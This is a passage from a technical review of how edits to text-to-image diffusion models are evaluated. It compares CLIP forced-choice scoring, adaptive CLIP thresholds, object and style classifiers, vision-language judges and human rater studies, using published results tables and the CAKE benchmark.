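The drawback is that the rule sets no minimum similarity, so it assigns every image to one caption or the other, even if the image resembles neither. Suppose an edit should change the president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, and the edited model draws an elderly man in a suit who is neither of them. If the image is very slightly closer to "Joe Biden", the edit counts as a success. An image of random static could also count as a success, and Gu and colleagues found that TIME often produced pure noise after many edits to the same model.

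On negative prompts, the same gap makes an edit look safer than it is. "A cat" and "a green cat" differ mostly in greenness, so the test detects only whether the cat turned green. A cat with five legs would pass. A brown dog would probably pass too, since it is no closer to a green cat than to an ordinary one. Specificity on TIMED therefore measures how often the edited attribute spreads to other subjects, and captures little other damage.

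Forced choice also works only if CLIP can tell the options apart. Orgad and colleagues used CLIP to label each figure as male or female in their experiment on gender and professions. They had to leave out the profession "mover" because CLIP couldn't classify the images.

### A minimum score for each prompt

Gu and colleagues call images that pass a forced choice without showing the intended result "false successful images". Their remedy, the adaptive CLIP threshold, requires an image to be about as close to the new caption as an image that the unedited model makes from that caption. For an edit from "the U.S. president" to "Joe Biden", it works as follows:

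1. Before the edit, give the unedited model the prompt "Joe Biden" and generate 50 images with different seeds. These are the ideal images.
2. Compute the CLIP score s of each ideal image with the caption "Joe Biden".
3. Calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the 50 scores, with σ² = Σ(s − μ)² / 49.
4. After the edit, generate images from "the U.S. president". An image succeeds if its score with "Joe Biden" is at least μ − 2σ.

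Each test prompt gets its own threshold, so "Joe Biden eating an apple" needs another 50 images. On prompts that the edit shouldn't affect, the image must match its own prompt. After an edit to the president, for example, an image generated from "flag of the United States" must still score well with that caption. Unlike a forced choice, this rule can detect a badly deformed flag.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ideal images of Joe Biden have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the threshold at 0.27. The edited model generates an image of a man that scores 0.24 with "Joe Biden" and 0.22 with "Donald Trump". The image passes the forced choice because 0.24 is more than 0.22, but it fails the threshold because 0.24 is well below 0.27.

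If the scores follow a normal distribution, as Gu and colleagues assume, 97.7% of ideal images lie above μ − 2σ, so a perfect edit would score about 98%. We can check this assumption with the unedited model, because on prompts outside the edit it is compared with itself. It scored 96.90% on CAKE (the test set Gu and colleagues built), 95.98% on RoAD and 95.15% on TIMED. The assumption seems good enough, though slightly optimistic.

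To choose the number of standard deviations, Gu and colleagues applied ReFACT to the role edits in RoAD and labeled the resulting images with Qwen-vl-max, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it who the person was, offered four names and "none of the above", and counted an image as a success if the model picked the intended person. They then measured how well several thresholds and the forced choice reproduced these labels, using macro-F1, which gives successes and failures equal weight. The threshold at two standard deviations matched the labels best, and the forced choice did worse than the thresholds. The pattern was the same with labels from people and from Kosmos-2, another such model.

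The agreement with human labels makes the case against forced choice fairly convincing for edits that replace one person with another. But the evidence covers only one editing method and only faces. Gu and colleagues also picked the best threshold on the same images they used to demonstrate its advantage, which somewhat inflates that advantage.

### The same edits under both rules

Arad and colleagues used forced choice on TIMED and RoAD, while Gu and colleagues used the threshold. Both worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored the edits with LAION's ViT-G/14. In the table, FC means forced choice, T means threshold, and all scores are percentages.

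| Test set | Model | Efficacy, FC | Efficacy, T | Generalization, FC | Generalization, T | Specificity, FC | Specificity, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.15 | 2.89 | 3.76 | 14.11 | 99.36 | 95.98 |
| | TIME | 52.18 | 28.78 | 42.74 | 37.42 | 75.36 | 82.60 |
| | ReFACT | 93.38 | 39.11 | 86.80 | 53.53 | 95.44 | 88.87 |
| TIMED | Unedited | 4.27 | 25.77 | 6.21 | 50.85 | 95.68 | 95.15 |
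| | TIME | 83.23 | 84.52 | 64.08 | 79.06 | 75.95 | 82.02 |
| | ReFACT | 98.19 | 65.38 | 88.02 | 70.87 | 79.18 | 86.31 |

ReFACT loses 54 points of efficacy on RoAD. Results for two other methods that Gu and colleagues tested suggest that the threshold isn't too strict. Their own method, MPE, leaves the model's weights alone and uses a language model to replace the outdated phrase in the prompt with the new name. It reached 90.89%. EMCID, which spreads each edit over several layers, reached 85.00%, so a method can change the weights and still pass. ReFACT's images mostly seem to have moved toward the new person without fully resembling them, which is also how Gu and colleagues describe them. They don't report forced-choice results for their own ReFACT images, so a less successful rerun of the method could explain part of the drop.

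The rule also changes which method scores better. Under forced choice, ReFACT scores higher than TIME on all three TIMED measures. With the threshold, TIME leads by 19 points on efficacy and 8 on generalization, but trails by 4 on specificity. A reader choosing between them for edits of color or material would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two papers.

I would not trust the threshold's advice on TIMED very far, because the unedited model passes half of the generalization prompts.

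An image of a brown puppy can score well with "a green puppy" because brown and green puppies have a lot in common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ideal images of "a green puppy" average 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the threshold is 0.27. An image of a brown puppy that scores 0.28 with "a green puppy" would pass. A forced choice between "a green puppy" and "a puppy" would reject it, because it scores higher with "a puppy".

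The ideal images can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues checked by hand that the generator could draw the people in CAKE, but they mention no such check for TIMED and seem to have kept the 43 entries that Orgad and colleagues filtered out. If the model draws round pizzas when prompted for square ones, the threshold comes from images of round pizzas, so an edit that changes nothing passes.

The weakness is similar on negative prompts. An image of a green cat still shows a cat, so its score with "a cat" may well pass the threshold. This could explain why specificity on TIMED is about six or seven points higher with the threshold for both TIME and ReFACT, while the unedited model's score barely changes. The pattern does not hold on RoAD, where TIME's specificity rises but ReFACT's falls.

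Extra words in the prompt make the threshold easier to pass. On RoAD, the unedited model passes 2.89% of the time on the edited phrase alone and 14.11% on the generalization prompts. In an image generated from "The Prince of Wales in the park", the park probably contributes to the score no matter who is pictured.

The two rules fail in different cases, so it would make sense to require both. An image should then be closer to the new caption than to the old one, and close enough to the new one. An image from a negative prompt should stay closer to its own caption than to the edited one, and score about as well as before. Gu and colleagues replaced the forced choice between captions instead of adding to it.

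Computing time is a smaller objection. Gu and colleagues estimate that generating and scoring the ideal images for CAKE's 1,500 prompts takes 155 hours on one graphics card. Others can reuse the published thresholds, but only with the same generator and CLIP model. The new rule halves scoring time, since it needs one score per image instead of two. But scoring takes only 0.12 seconds per caption, while generating the image takes 7.32 seconds, so total evaluation time falls by under 2%, not by half as Gu and colleagues say.

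### Changing the CLIP model

Under forced choice on TIMED, TIME's efficacy is 88% with ViT-B/32 and 83% with ViT-G/14. Its generalization falls from 69% to 64%, while its specificity rises from 68% to 76%. The CLIP model may not be the only reason, since the two set-ups may also differ in other details, such as the seeds and the exact edit settings.

The unedited model gives a cleaner comparison because no one had to reproduce an edit. Its specificity is 90.13% with the smaller CLIP model and 95.68% with the larger one. This 5.6-point difference accounts for most of the 7.6 points that TIME seems to gain in specificity.

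Comparing drops in score is therefore safer than comparing the scores themselves. TIME lowers specificity by 21.8 points when measured with the smaller model and by 19.7 with the larger one, so the two give fairly similar estimates of how much harm the edit does.

ViT-B/32 also captures less detail from each image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces images of 512 by 512 pixels, which must be shrunk to 224 by 224 for ViT-B/32. The model then divides the input into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each covering an area about 73 pixels wide in the original. An edit to something small, such as an earring, could easily go undetected.

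### Word order, binding and counting

CLIP has more trouble with how the parts of a scene fit together than with which objects are in it. Winoground, a common test of this, pairs images whose captions use the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on it, according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025).

CLIP has a related weakness in attribute binding, the ability to connect each property to the right object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes an image of a red square and a green circle. When CLIP was given the prompt "a green square", its attention split between the two shapes, although neither matches the prompt.

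Newer encoders still have this problem. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 models from the CLIP family and from SigLIP, a more recent family of image-and-text encoders. Each model received an image of two or three objects, the correct caption, and other captions with the colors or positions swapped. All the models had serious trouble, though SigLIP did better than CLIP. Captions that repeated an object or a color also caused errors. Realistic backgrounds helped the models with positions but made it harder to match colors to objects.

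Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, found even worse results with a stricter test. They made 1,776 pairs of images that differ in only one detail, such as a tin that is red in one and blue in the other. Each image has its own caption, so matching both images against both captions gives four scores per pair. An encoder passes only if both correct image-caption combinations score higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. All 22 encoders performed at or below chance.

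CLIP can still do better than chance on a forced choice about color. A model that always prefers "a red tin" to "a blue tin", whatever the picture shows, is right about every red tin, and so about half of all images, but it never passes the test of Delisle and Perona. Their scenes also contain many objects, and the change affects only 8% of the pixels on average, whereas TIMED's images mostly have a single subject. With ViT-G/14, 93% of the images that the unedited model made from prompts like "a green puppy" counted as green, compared with 6% of those from "a puppy". The filter on TIMED favors entries that CLIP handles well, but the gap is still far too large to be explained by guessing.

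The danger is greater with prompts that name several objects. If an edit meant to make dogs green is tested on "a dog and a cat" and turns the cat green instead, the CLIP score may not reflect the error. That makes CLIP a poor tool for detecting attribute leakage.

The evidence on other weaknesses is thinner:

- **Counting.** CompoSET has 100 pairs that differ in the number of objects, but the result above covers all types of change together. The generator is unreliable here as well. Basu and colleagues left counting out of their main analysis because Stable Diffusion so often drew the wrong number.
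- **Negation.** Delisle and Perona cite a theoretical argument that a single space of CLIP-like vectors can't represent content, binding, spatial relations and negation all at once. Someone who wants to confirm that an edit removed cars should therefore look for a lower score with "a car", not a higher one with "a street without cars".
- **Text in images.** None of CompoSET's 16 types of change involves writing, so it offers no guidance on an edited model that, say, stops imitating Van Gogh but still paints his signature.

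Further training helps with some of this. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over the original CLIP of 21.9% on a test of word order and 14.4% on relations between objects, but only 5.8% on attributes, which most TIMED edits change.

### When the generator and the judge are related

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so a CLIP judge may share some of its mistakes, even though the two are separate networks and the judge scores the finished image without access to the vectors that produced it. For example, if both encoders give nearly the same vector to "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", the generator will often mix up the colors and the judge will often fail to detect the error. In the forced-choice formula, t_new − t_old is then close to zero, so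 small accidental details in the image decide the result.

Such mistakes can be common. Sbrolli and colleagues generated their test images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and checked the colors by asking Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about images, about each object in turn. Among the images that had the right two objects on a white background, only 39% also had the right colors. Gemma's answers matched human annotators' answers more than 94% of the time. If they had used CLIP for this check, many of the wrong images would presumably have passed.

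ReFACT's optimization relies on the contrast between "Joe Biden" and "Donald Trump" in one CLIP model, and the forced choice tests the same contrast with a different one. An edit could do well on both without producing a recognizable Biden.

The results on TIMED fit this suspicion. ReFACT's efficacy falls from 98% to 65% when the threshold replaces the forced choice, while TIME, which doesn't optimize any such contrast, stays at about 84%. This is weak evidence, though, because the threshold is also a CLIP score and is unreliable for the attribute edits in TIMED.

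Switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-G/14 can't rule out shared errors, because both are CLIP models. Testing for them would require people or a different kind of model to score the same images from several editing methods. If ReFACT's scores then dropped more than TIME's, shared errors would be a likely reason. Gu and colleagues' labels from Qwen-vl-max and from people come closest to such a test, but they cover only ReFACT. The same concern applies to Basu and colleagues' search for the layers to edit, which also relied on CLIP scores.

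## Classifiers, question-answering models and human raters

A CLIP judge may share mistakes with a generator that encodes its prompts with CLIP, so many researchers instead score edited models with image classifiers, models that answer questions about pictures, or human raters. Most of the evidence on these judges comes from concept erasure, the removal of objects and styles from a generator, so it is less informative about updated facts or changed defaults.

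### Object classifiers

An image classifier computes a score z for each label on a fixed list and turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The top-1 prediction is the label with the highest probability. The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier gives a top-1 prediction even if the picture shows nothing on its list of labels.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced a test that others still use. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), fine-tunes the model's weights to steer it away from a named concept. They made ten edited models, each with one object class erased, and generated 500 images per class from prompts such as "an image of a church". They classified the images with ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table gives the percentage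 of images for which its top-1 prediction was the object in the prompt.

| Erased class | Erased class, before | After | Other nine classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 85.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

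The cassette player result is almost useless because ResNet-50 rarely recognized cassette players even before the edit. Either Stable Diffusion draws them badly or the classifier gives them a similar label, such as "tape player". *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (2024) dropped this class because ResNet-50 identified it less than half the time.

The parachute result may be too favorable. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that ESD sometimes removed only an object's distinctive parts, such as the ribs of a parachute or the crosses on a church. Most people would still call the object without ribs a parachute, but ResNet-50 might pick another label, and the image would then count as a successful removal.

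The classifier rarely detects a French horn in the edited images, but it would give the same score if they showed a trumpet, an empty room or a gray smear. The other nine classes offer a hint about what the images show instead, since their accuracy fell by 26 points and Gandikota and colleagues saw distortions in the images. But accuracy alone can't show whether a golf ball, for example, is distorted or missing.

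In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) examined which labels a classifier gave the images in place of the removed object's label. The classifier had only 20 object labels. After ESD removed an object, the images usually contained nothing identifiable and looked a bit like waves or foliage, so the classifier mostly labeled them "Sea" or "Trees". Another method, SalUn, redirects the target to a random concept, so its images kept the outline of some object, and the most common replacement label varied among 11 objects. Removal accuracy counts both outcomes as successes. When the target was the sea, ESD scored relatively badly, probably because its usual wavy output still looked like the sea. Publishing the replacement labels requires no extra measurements and would expose this kind of problem.

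Standard classifiers are trained on photographs, which makes them less reliable on generated images. *TILDE* (2026) found that they often mislabeled images from the unedited Stable Diffusion. ResNet-50 is still used for evaluation, for example in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), but that paper guides training with a different classifier, InceptionV3. If one network did both jobs, the edited model could learn to evade it while still generating the object.

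### Style classifiers

Styles are harder to classify because they have no sharp boundaries. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of artists' real paintings. It identified the style of 85.4% of unseen paintings but only 56.7% of images from a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on the same collection. Some of the gap may come from the generator imitating styles poorly. Whatever the cause, a test that used this classifier would count more than four in ten images as "style removed" before any edit to the model.

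To solve this, they built a new dataset by taking photographs of 20 kinds of object and using a photo-editing service to convert each photograph into 60 styles. They then trained both the generator and the classifier on the converted images, and the classifier identified 98% of the generated styles.

This design also stops the classifier from using subject matter as a shortcut, because every object in UnlearnCanvas appears in every style. Painters have favorite subjects, so a classifier trained on real paintings could learn to recognize Dalí by his melting watches. Basu and colleagues used the prompt "melting watch painting in the style of Salvador Dali" in their style experiments. If an edit removed Dalí's style but left the watch, such a classifier might still detect his style, and the edit would wrongly count as a failure. However, the styles in UnlearnCanvas are filters that the generator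 has just learned, so the 98% may not carry over to an ordinary Stable Diffusion model imitating a real painter.

Even a reliable classifier measures only what it was built to detect. Zhang and colleagues measured a style-removal accuracy of 98.58% for ESD and 98.40% for UCE (Unified Concept Editing, a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers). When they prompted the same edited models for objects, the object classifier recognized the prompted object in 94% of ESD's images but only 48% of UCE's.

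Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compared edited models with models that had never seen the target style. The models that had never seen Van Gogh's style consistently produced the same wrong style when asked for a Van Gogh, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. Models edited with ESD and EDiff had removal scores of 100% and 98%, but their images were neutral or inconsistent in style. Cho and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show real forgetting. This matters if the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the paintings, though a neutral picture may satisfy an artist who only wants the imitations to stop.

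### Yes-or-no questions

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and replies in words, so it can check for any concept that can be named in a question. *Erasing with Precision* (2025), for example, uses PaliGemma as a judge and asks it "Is {concept} in this image? Answer Yes or No", with the erased concept filled in. *TILDE* switched to questions of this type because the answers of Qwen2.5-VL, another such model, matched manual inspection better than the classifiers' labels did.

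The main worry is that the question suggests its own answer. Vision-language models sometimes report details that aren't there, and after a successful removal, most images give them an opportunity to do so. Let t be the true share of images that show the target, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of the remaining images for which it wrongly answers yes. Then

measured share = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

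Suppose that 5% of images still show the target and that m and f are both 10%. The measured share is then 14%, and about two thirds of those detections are false alarms. An evaluator can estimate f from pictures that certainly lack the target and solve the equation for t. This correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the edited model's images, which may contain something vaguely like the target.

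The wording also matters. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eight question-answering judges on 600 generated images. Three people, from a pool of 36, labeled each image. The agreement measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If nine in ten images contain a dog, a judge that always answers yes agrees with people 90% of the time but has a κ of 0.

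The best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.74 when it answered a separate question about each object and property, and 0.48 when it answered a single question about the whole prompt. All eight judges scored lower, by 0.01 to 0.19, when a question contained a negation, such as "is the bench non-wooden?". Individual annotators scored 0.66 against the majority of the other two. The judges were compared with the majority of all three, which is an easier reference, but the best one seems about as reliable as a person on these questions.

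A model can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench, so Elfatairy and colleagues first check that the image contains a bench. Tests of edits need the same precaution, because a "no" to "Is the dog green?" may mean that the dog is brown or that there is no dog.

For removals, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) checks the rest of the picture separately. A language model lists every physical thing in the prompt except the target, and the judge looks for each one. If an edit removes Mickey Mouse from a scene with a bench and a fountain, both should remain. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) also generates questions from the prompt. It adds a model trained on human feedback that scores and locates visual flaws, because the answer to "Is there a bench?" may still be yes when the bench is badly distorted.

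Moon and colleagues detect the target itself by first showing the judge three example images of it. On labeled test sets, InternVL2.5-8B had an accuracy of 83.2% on cartoon characters and 82.5% on art styles, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 85.1% and 76.1%. With error rates of 15% to 24%, a gap of a few points between two editing methods is weak evidence of a real difference. *Mosaic* (2026) also uses three example images but gives the judge the original prompt as well, which could bias the answer by indicating what to expect.

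### Agreement between judges and people

Several benchmarks compare newer judges with human answers. *GenOlympiad* (2026) and *TRACE-Bench* (2026) break an image's requirements into questions with definite answers, and *KnowVis* (2026) does this for prompts that require world knowledge. The judge in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts images by how much of a harmful concept they show. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), the judges decide which of two images expresses a cultural value more strongly.

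| Source | Task | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GenOlympiad* | 365 pass/fail questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% |
| *TRACE-Bench* | Yes-or-no checklists for 400 images | Four Gemini and GPT models | 85.4–88.4% |
| *KnowVis* | Yes-or-no checklists | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | κ = 0.82 |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | One of four labels for each of 328 images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% |
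| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | Comparison of 60 image pairs | Gemini, the best of three | κ = 0.30 |

Judges clearly do better on concrete questions than on questions of degree, although the percentages and κ values aren't directly comparable. In the study of harmful concepts, 20 annotators and the judge chose among "full", "partial", "safe" and "not relevant". Agreement rose from 62.2% to 82.6% when the researchers merged "safe" with "partial", so more than half of the disagreements were between those two labels. This is a problem for tests of removal, since edits often leave partial traces.

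Comparing images from before and after an edit may be harder still. In the study of cultural values, a majority of the human annotators rated 30 of the 60 pairs "about the same", but a majority of the judges did so for only 5. A judge that compares an edited model's image with the original might therefore report changes that people would consider negligible. This evidence is indirect because the task did not involve editing, and the annotators agreed with each other only 54% of the time.

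Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. The three judges in that study had an average κ of 0.55 with each other, far above the 0.12 to 0.30 they reached with the human majority. So although *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same accuracies from four judges, all four could share an error.

Results can also change from run to run. In *KnowVis*, κ fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when the researchers reran the same judge with the same settings. Some questions also can't be answered from the image alone. On 117 such questions in *GenOlympiad*, the judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% when the procedure first grounded the question in evidence.

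An automated judge that often errs on single images can still rank models well if its errors affect all models about equally. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed less with people on individual items than the benchmark's main judge did, but its ranking of ten generators had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Errors may be less evenly spread across editing methods, since a method that leaves half an object behind probably causes more judging errors than one that replaces it completely. It is therefore safer to have people label a sample of images from each method.

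### LocoGen's human study

Basu and colleagues used human raters to check the layers that LocoGen had located. They made three image pairs for each of 11 prompts (one of them listed twice) with each of four models: Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SD-XL and OpenJourney, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. Five people rated each of the 132 pairs from 1 (the style, object or fact had not changed) to 5 (it had changed as much as possible).

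The headline result is that LocoGen's layers had an effect in 92.58% of pairs. That figure is actually the share of ratings above 1 (611 of 660), and a barely visible change is enough for a rating above 1. The counts, means and bottom row of the table follow from the published percentages.

| Attribute | Ratings | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 360 | 90.28% | 63.61% | 37.50% | 13.89% | 3.05 |
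| Object | 180 | 92.22% | 81.11% | 62.22% | 39.44% | 3.75 |
| Fact | 120 | 100% | 95.83% | 86.67% | 59.17% | 4.42 |
| All | 660 | 92.58% | 74.24% | 53.18% | 29.09% | 3.49 |

If success requires a rating of at least 4, the overall rate drops to 53%. The rate for facts is still very high, but it is based on only two prompts, "british monarch" and "president of the united states". For style, raters typically judged that the layers removed some of it. Ratings also varied by model, with 62% at 4 or 5 for OpenJourney and 43% for Stable Diffusion 2.

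Basu and colleagues made these images by changing the prompt at the located layers rather than editing weights, so the ratings support the choice of layers but are not direct evidence about LocoEdit.

The design also favored high ratings. The original was always on the left and the modified image on the right, both labeled, and the question asked whether the attribute had been decreased, modified or updated. The study included no pairs in which nothing relevant had changed, so its results can't show how often people would give such a pair a 2. Raters judged only the target attribute, so a pair could still get a 5 if the edit removed the Van Gogh style but also badly distorted the house.

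### Asking people about side effects

Gandikota and colleagues did ask raters about styles other than the erased one. In their study of five contemporary artists and art series, 13 participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, they saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. Some of the sixth images came from a model edited to erase that artist's style, and others from a model edited to erase a different artist's style.

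| Sixth image | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
| ESD, this artist erased | 1.12 |
| ESD, a different artist erased | 2.92 |

ESD lowered the rating by 2.09 points for the erased artist and by 0.29 for the others. The two other methods in the study, which don't change the weights, lowered the other artists' ratings by 0.71 and 0.77 points. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ESD doesn't interfere with other styles, but the drop of 0.29 suggests a small loss. The 95% intervals around the two means, ±0.15 and ±0.18, barely overlap. These intervals may be too narrow, since so few people supplied all the ratings, and there is no measure of agreement between raters.

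The question about authorship has the same weakness as a style classifier, because a ruined picture would also get a 1. The test of interference was also fairly easy, because it used the other artists in the study rather than the similar artist the researchers had already paired with each one. For a model with Thomas Kinkade's style removed, it would have been harder to test on Nicky Boehme, the painter they chose as most like him.

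Asking raters separate questions solves part of this problem. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), three raters judged 20 images from the original model and 20 from a model edited with UCE to remove "cat". A majority recognized the cat in 18 images before the edit and 1 after. The other things in the prompt and the setting were correct in 18 images before and 17 after, and the relations between them were correct in 17 before and 16 after. So UCE seems to have removed the cat and kept the scene. But this test covers one concept and 20 images per model, and 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

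The user study in *ScaleErasure* (2026) was broader. Ten people compared 20 shuffled groups of images with the unedited model's versions and rated removal, preservation of unrelated regions and naturalness from 1 to 5. The published scores are totals out of 1,000, which look higher than they are because the lowest possible total is 200. The totals also don't show how much the raters agreed. One version of ESD scored 612, 608 and 621, or about 3 out of 5 on each question. Another version and the winning method both scored higher on all three. Better removal usually comes with worse preservation, so the raters may have given the images they liked best high marks on everything.

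To measure side effects, a rater needs to see two images made from the same prompt and seed, one from the unedited model and one from the edited model, in random order and without labels. Some prompts should name the target and others its neighbors, so a test of removing Van Gogh should include pairs generated from prompts that name Monet. Raters should be able to answer "about the same", and some pairs should come from the unedited model alone, with two different seeds, to measure how much difference raters report without an edit.

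Raters need to judge the target, the rest of the scene and the picture quality separately, ideally with different people for each. Someone who checks whether the scene matches the prompt has to read the prompt, but someone who identifies the artist shouldn't see a name.

The number of images matters more than the number of raters. Five ratings of one pair make the verdict on that pair less noisy but give no information about other prompts. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the share of neighbors drawn correctly takes roughly 200 images per model in an ordinary unpaired comparison, ten times as many as the cat study used.

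## Generalization to paraphrases and combined facts

Suppose an edit makes the prompt "the president of the United States" produce a picture of Tim Cook. If the model has learned this as a fact, it should also draw Cook in a new setting, such as "the president of the United States eating an apple", and when the prompt is reworded as "the U.S. president". If another edit has made Jeff Bezos the male lead of *Titanic*, a prompt that mentions both roles should produce both men.

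A single generalization score can hide the difference between performance on paraphrases and on combined facts, especially on RoAD, which has few rewordings. Gu and colleagues built the CAKE dataset (Counterfactual Assessment of Text-to-image Knowledge Editing) to test each separately.

### What an edit to the last subject token can reach

ReFACT attaches a new fact to the last token of the subject, which is "States" for "the President of the United States". The key k\* is the average vector of that token over prompts such as "An image of the President of the United States". A token's vector in CLIP depends only on that token and the ones before it, so adding "eating an apple" to the end of the prompt doesn't change the vector of "States". The edited matrix therefore gets the same input and returns the same new output.

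For any other input k, ReFACT's formula shows how much of the edit gets through:

Ŵk − Wk = s (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

W and Ŵ are the matrix before and after the edit, v\* is the new output, and C is the matrix describing the layer's usual inputs. The edit takes full effect when s is 1 and has no effect when s is 0.

"The U.S. president" ends in a different token, and nothing in the method makes s large for it. The edit can still carry over to a paraphrase if the two vectors happen to be similar. Arad and colleagues show images in which an edit to "a cat" carried over to "kitten", and an edit to Canada's prime minister carried over to the abbreviation "PM". The same overlap can also do harm, because "Flag of the United States" also ends in "States" and the edit may well change the flag.

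Two edited facts in one prompt should be harder still. ReFACT chooses v\* so that the whole prompt's vector resembles that of "Tim Cook" alone, with no obvious way to represent Bezos as well. The tokens of the second role also attend to those of the first, so their vectors differ from the ones used in the edit. Arad and colleagues show an easier case, in which only one of the two objects was edited. Their model, which draws apples as avocados, still produced both an avocado and a lemon from "An apple and a lemon".

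### DeepFloyd and generic prompts

All this depends on CLIP's one-way attention. DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, has two-way attention, so adding "eating an apple" changes the vector of "States", and an edit to that token could fail even when only the setting is new.

LocoEdit's edits to DeepFloyd produced meaningless images for styles, objects and facts. Basu and colleagues attribute this to T5 spreading information to tokens after the subject, and their plot of its attention for "a house in the style of van gogh" shows strong links between tokens in both directions. They suspect that editing every token instead would destroy too much other information.

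This explanation seems incomplete. Later tokens can attend to the subject in CLIP too, and CLIP's end-of-sequence token summarizes the whole prompt. An edit that missed part of the concept should also leave some of Van Gogh's style in the image rather than produce nonsense. Basu and colleagues used the same penalty, λ = 0.01, for every model, and that value may suit T5's vectors badly. Testing other values on DeepFloyd would help distinguish these explanations.

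An appendix to the same paper tests LocoEdit on generic prompts. Basu and colleagues combined 80 everyday objects with four locations (beach, forest, city and house) and compared average CLIP scores, which measure how well the images match their prompts. The scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Model | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
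| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

This test, which they describe as robustness to generic prompts, measures side effects, since none of the 320 prompts rewords the edited concept. The style edit seems to do almost no harm, but the drop of 0.64 after an object edit is harder to interpret. It could be a slight loss on every prompt, or a severe loss of 10 points on about 20 of them.

### The CAKE dataset

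CAKE has 100 entries, each with two counterfactual edits and 15 test prompts. Gu and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest 100 roles and 20 well-known people, then randomly assigned a person to each role.

| Test | Prompts per entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1 | The president of the United States |
| Generality | 5 | The president of the United States in a meeting |
| KgeMap | 3 | The U.S. president eating strawberries |
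| Compo | 3 | The president of the United States and the Titanic male lead hiking in the mountains |
| Specificity | 3 | Flag of the United States |

KgeMap (short for "knowledge mapping") tests an edited fact with new wording, and Compo tests two edited facts together. The KgeMap prompts also add a setting, so KgeMap scores compare fairly with generality scores but not with efficacy scores. For each entry, the researchers make the first edit, run every test except Compo, add the second edit to the same model and then run Compo. They generate ten images per prompt and score them with the adaptive CLIP threshold.

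The paper that proposed MPE compared it with ReFACT, EMCID and an adapted version of TIME. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced EMCID in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Like ReFACT, EMCID edits the text encoder and takes its key from the last subject token. But it chooses the new output so that both the text vector and the denoising network's noise estimates match those for the desired result.

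All scores in the next table are percentages. The last column is the geometric mean of the other five.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | KgeMap | Compo | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 | 3.09 | 3.10 | 1.73 | 96.90 | 0.0 |
| TIME | 3.50 | 12.68 | 10.37 | 4.80 | 85.80 | 11.4 |
| ReFACT | 33.70 | 42.46 | 34.10 | 35.73 | 31.19 | 35.2 |
| EMCID | 82.60 | 48.48 | 39.43 | 40.83 | 19.97 | 41.9 |
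| MPE | 94.40 | 88.84 | 63.07 | 72.70 | 71.20 | 77.2 |

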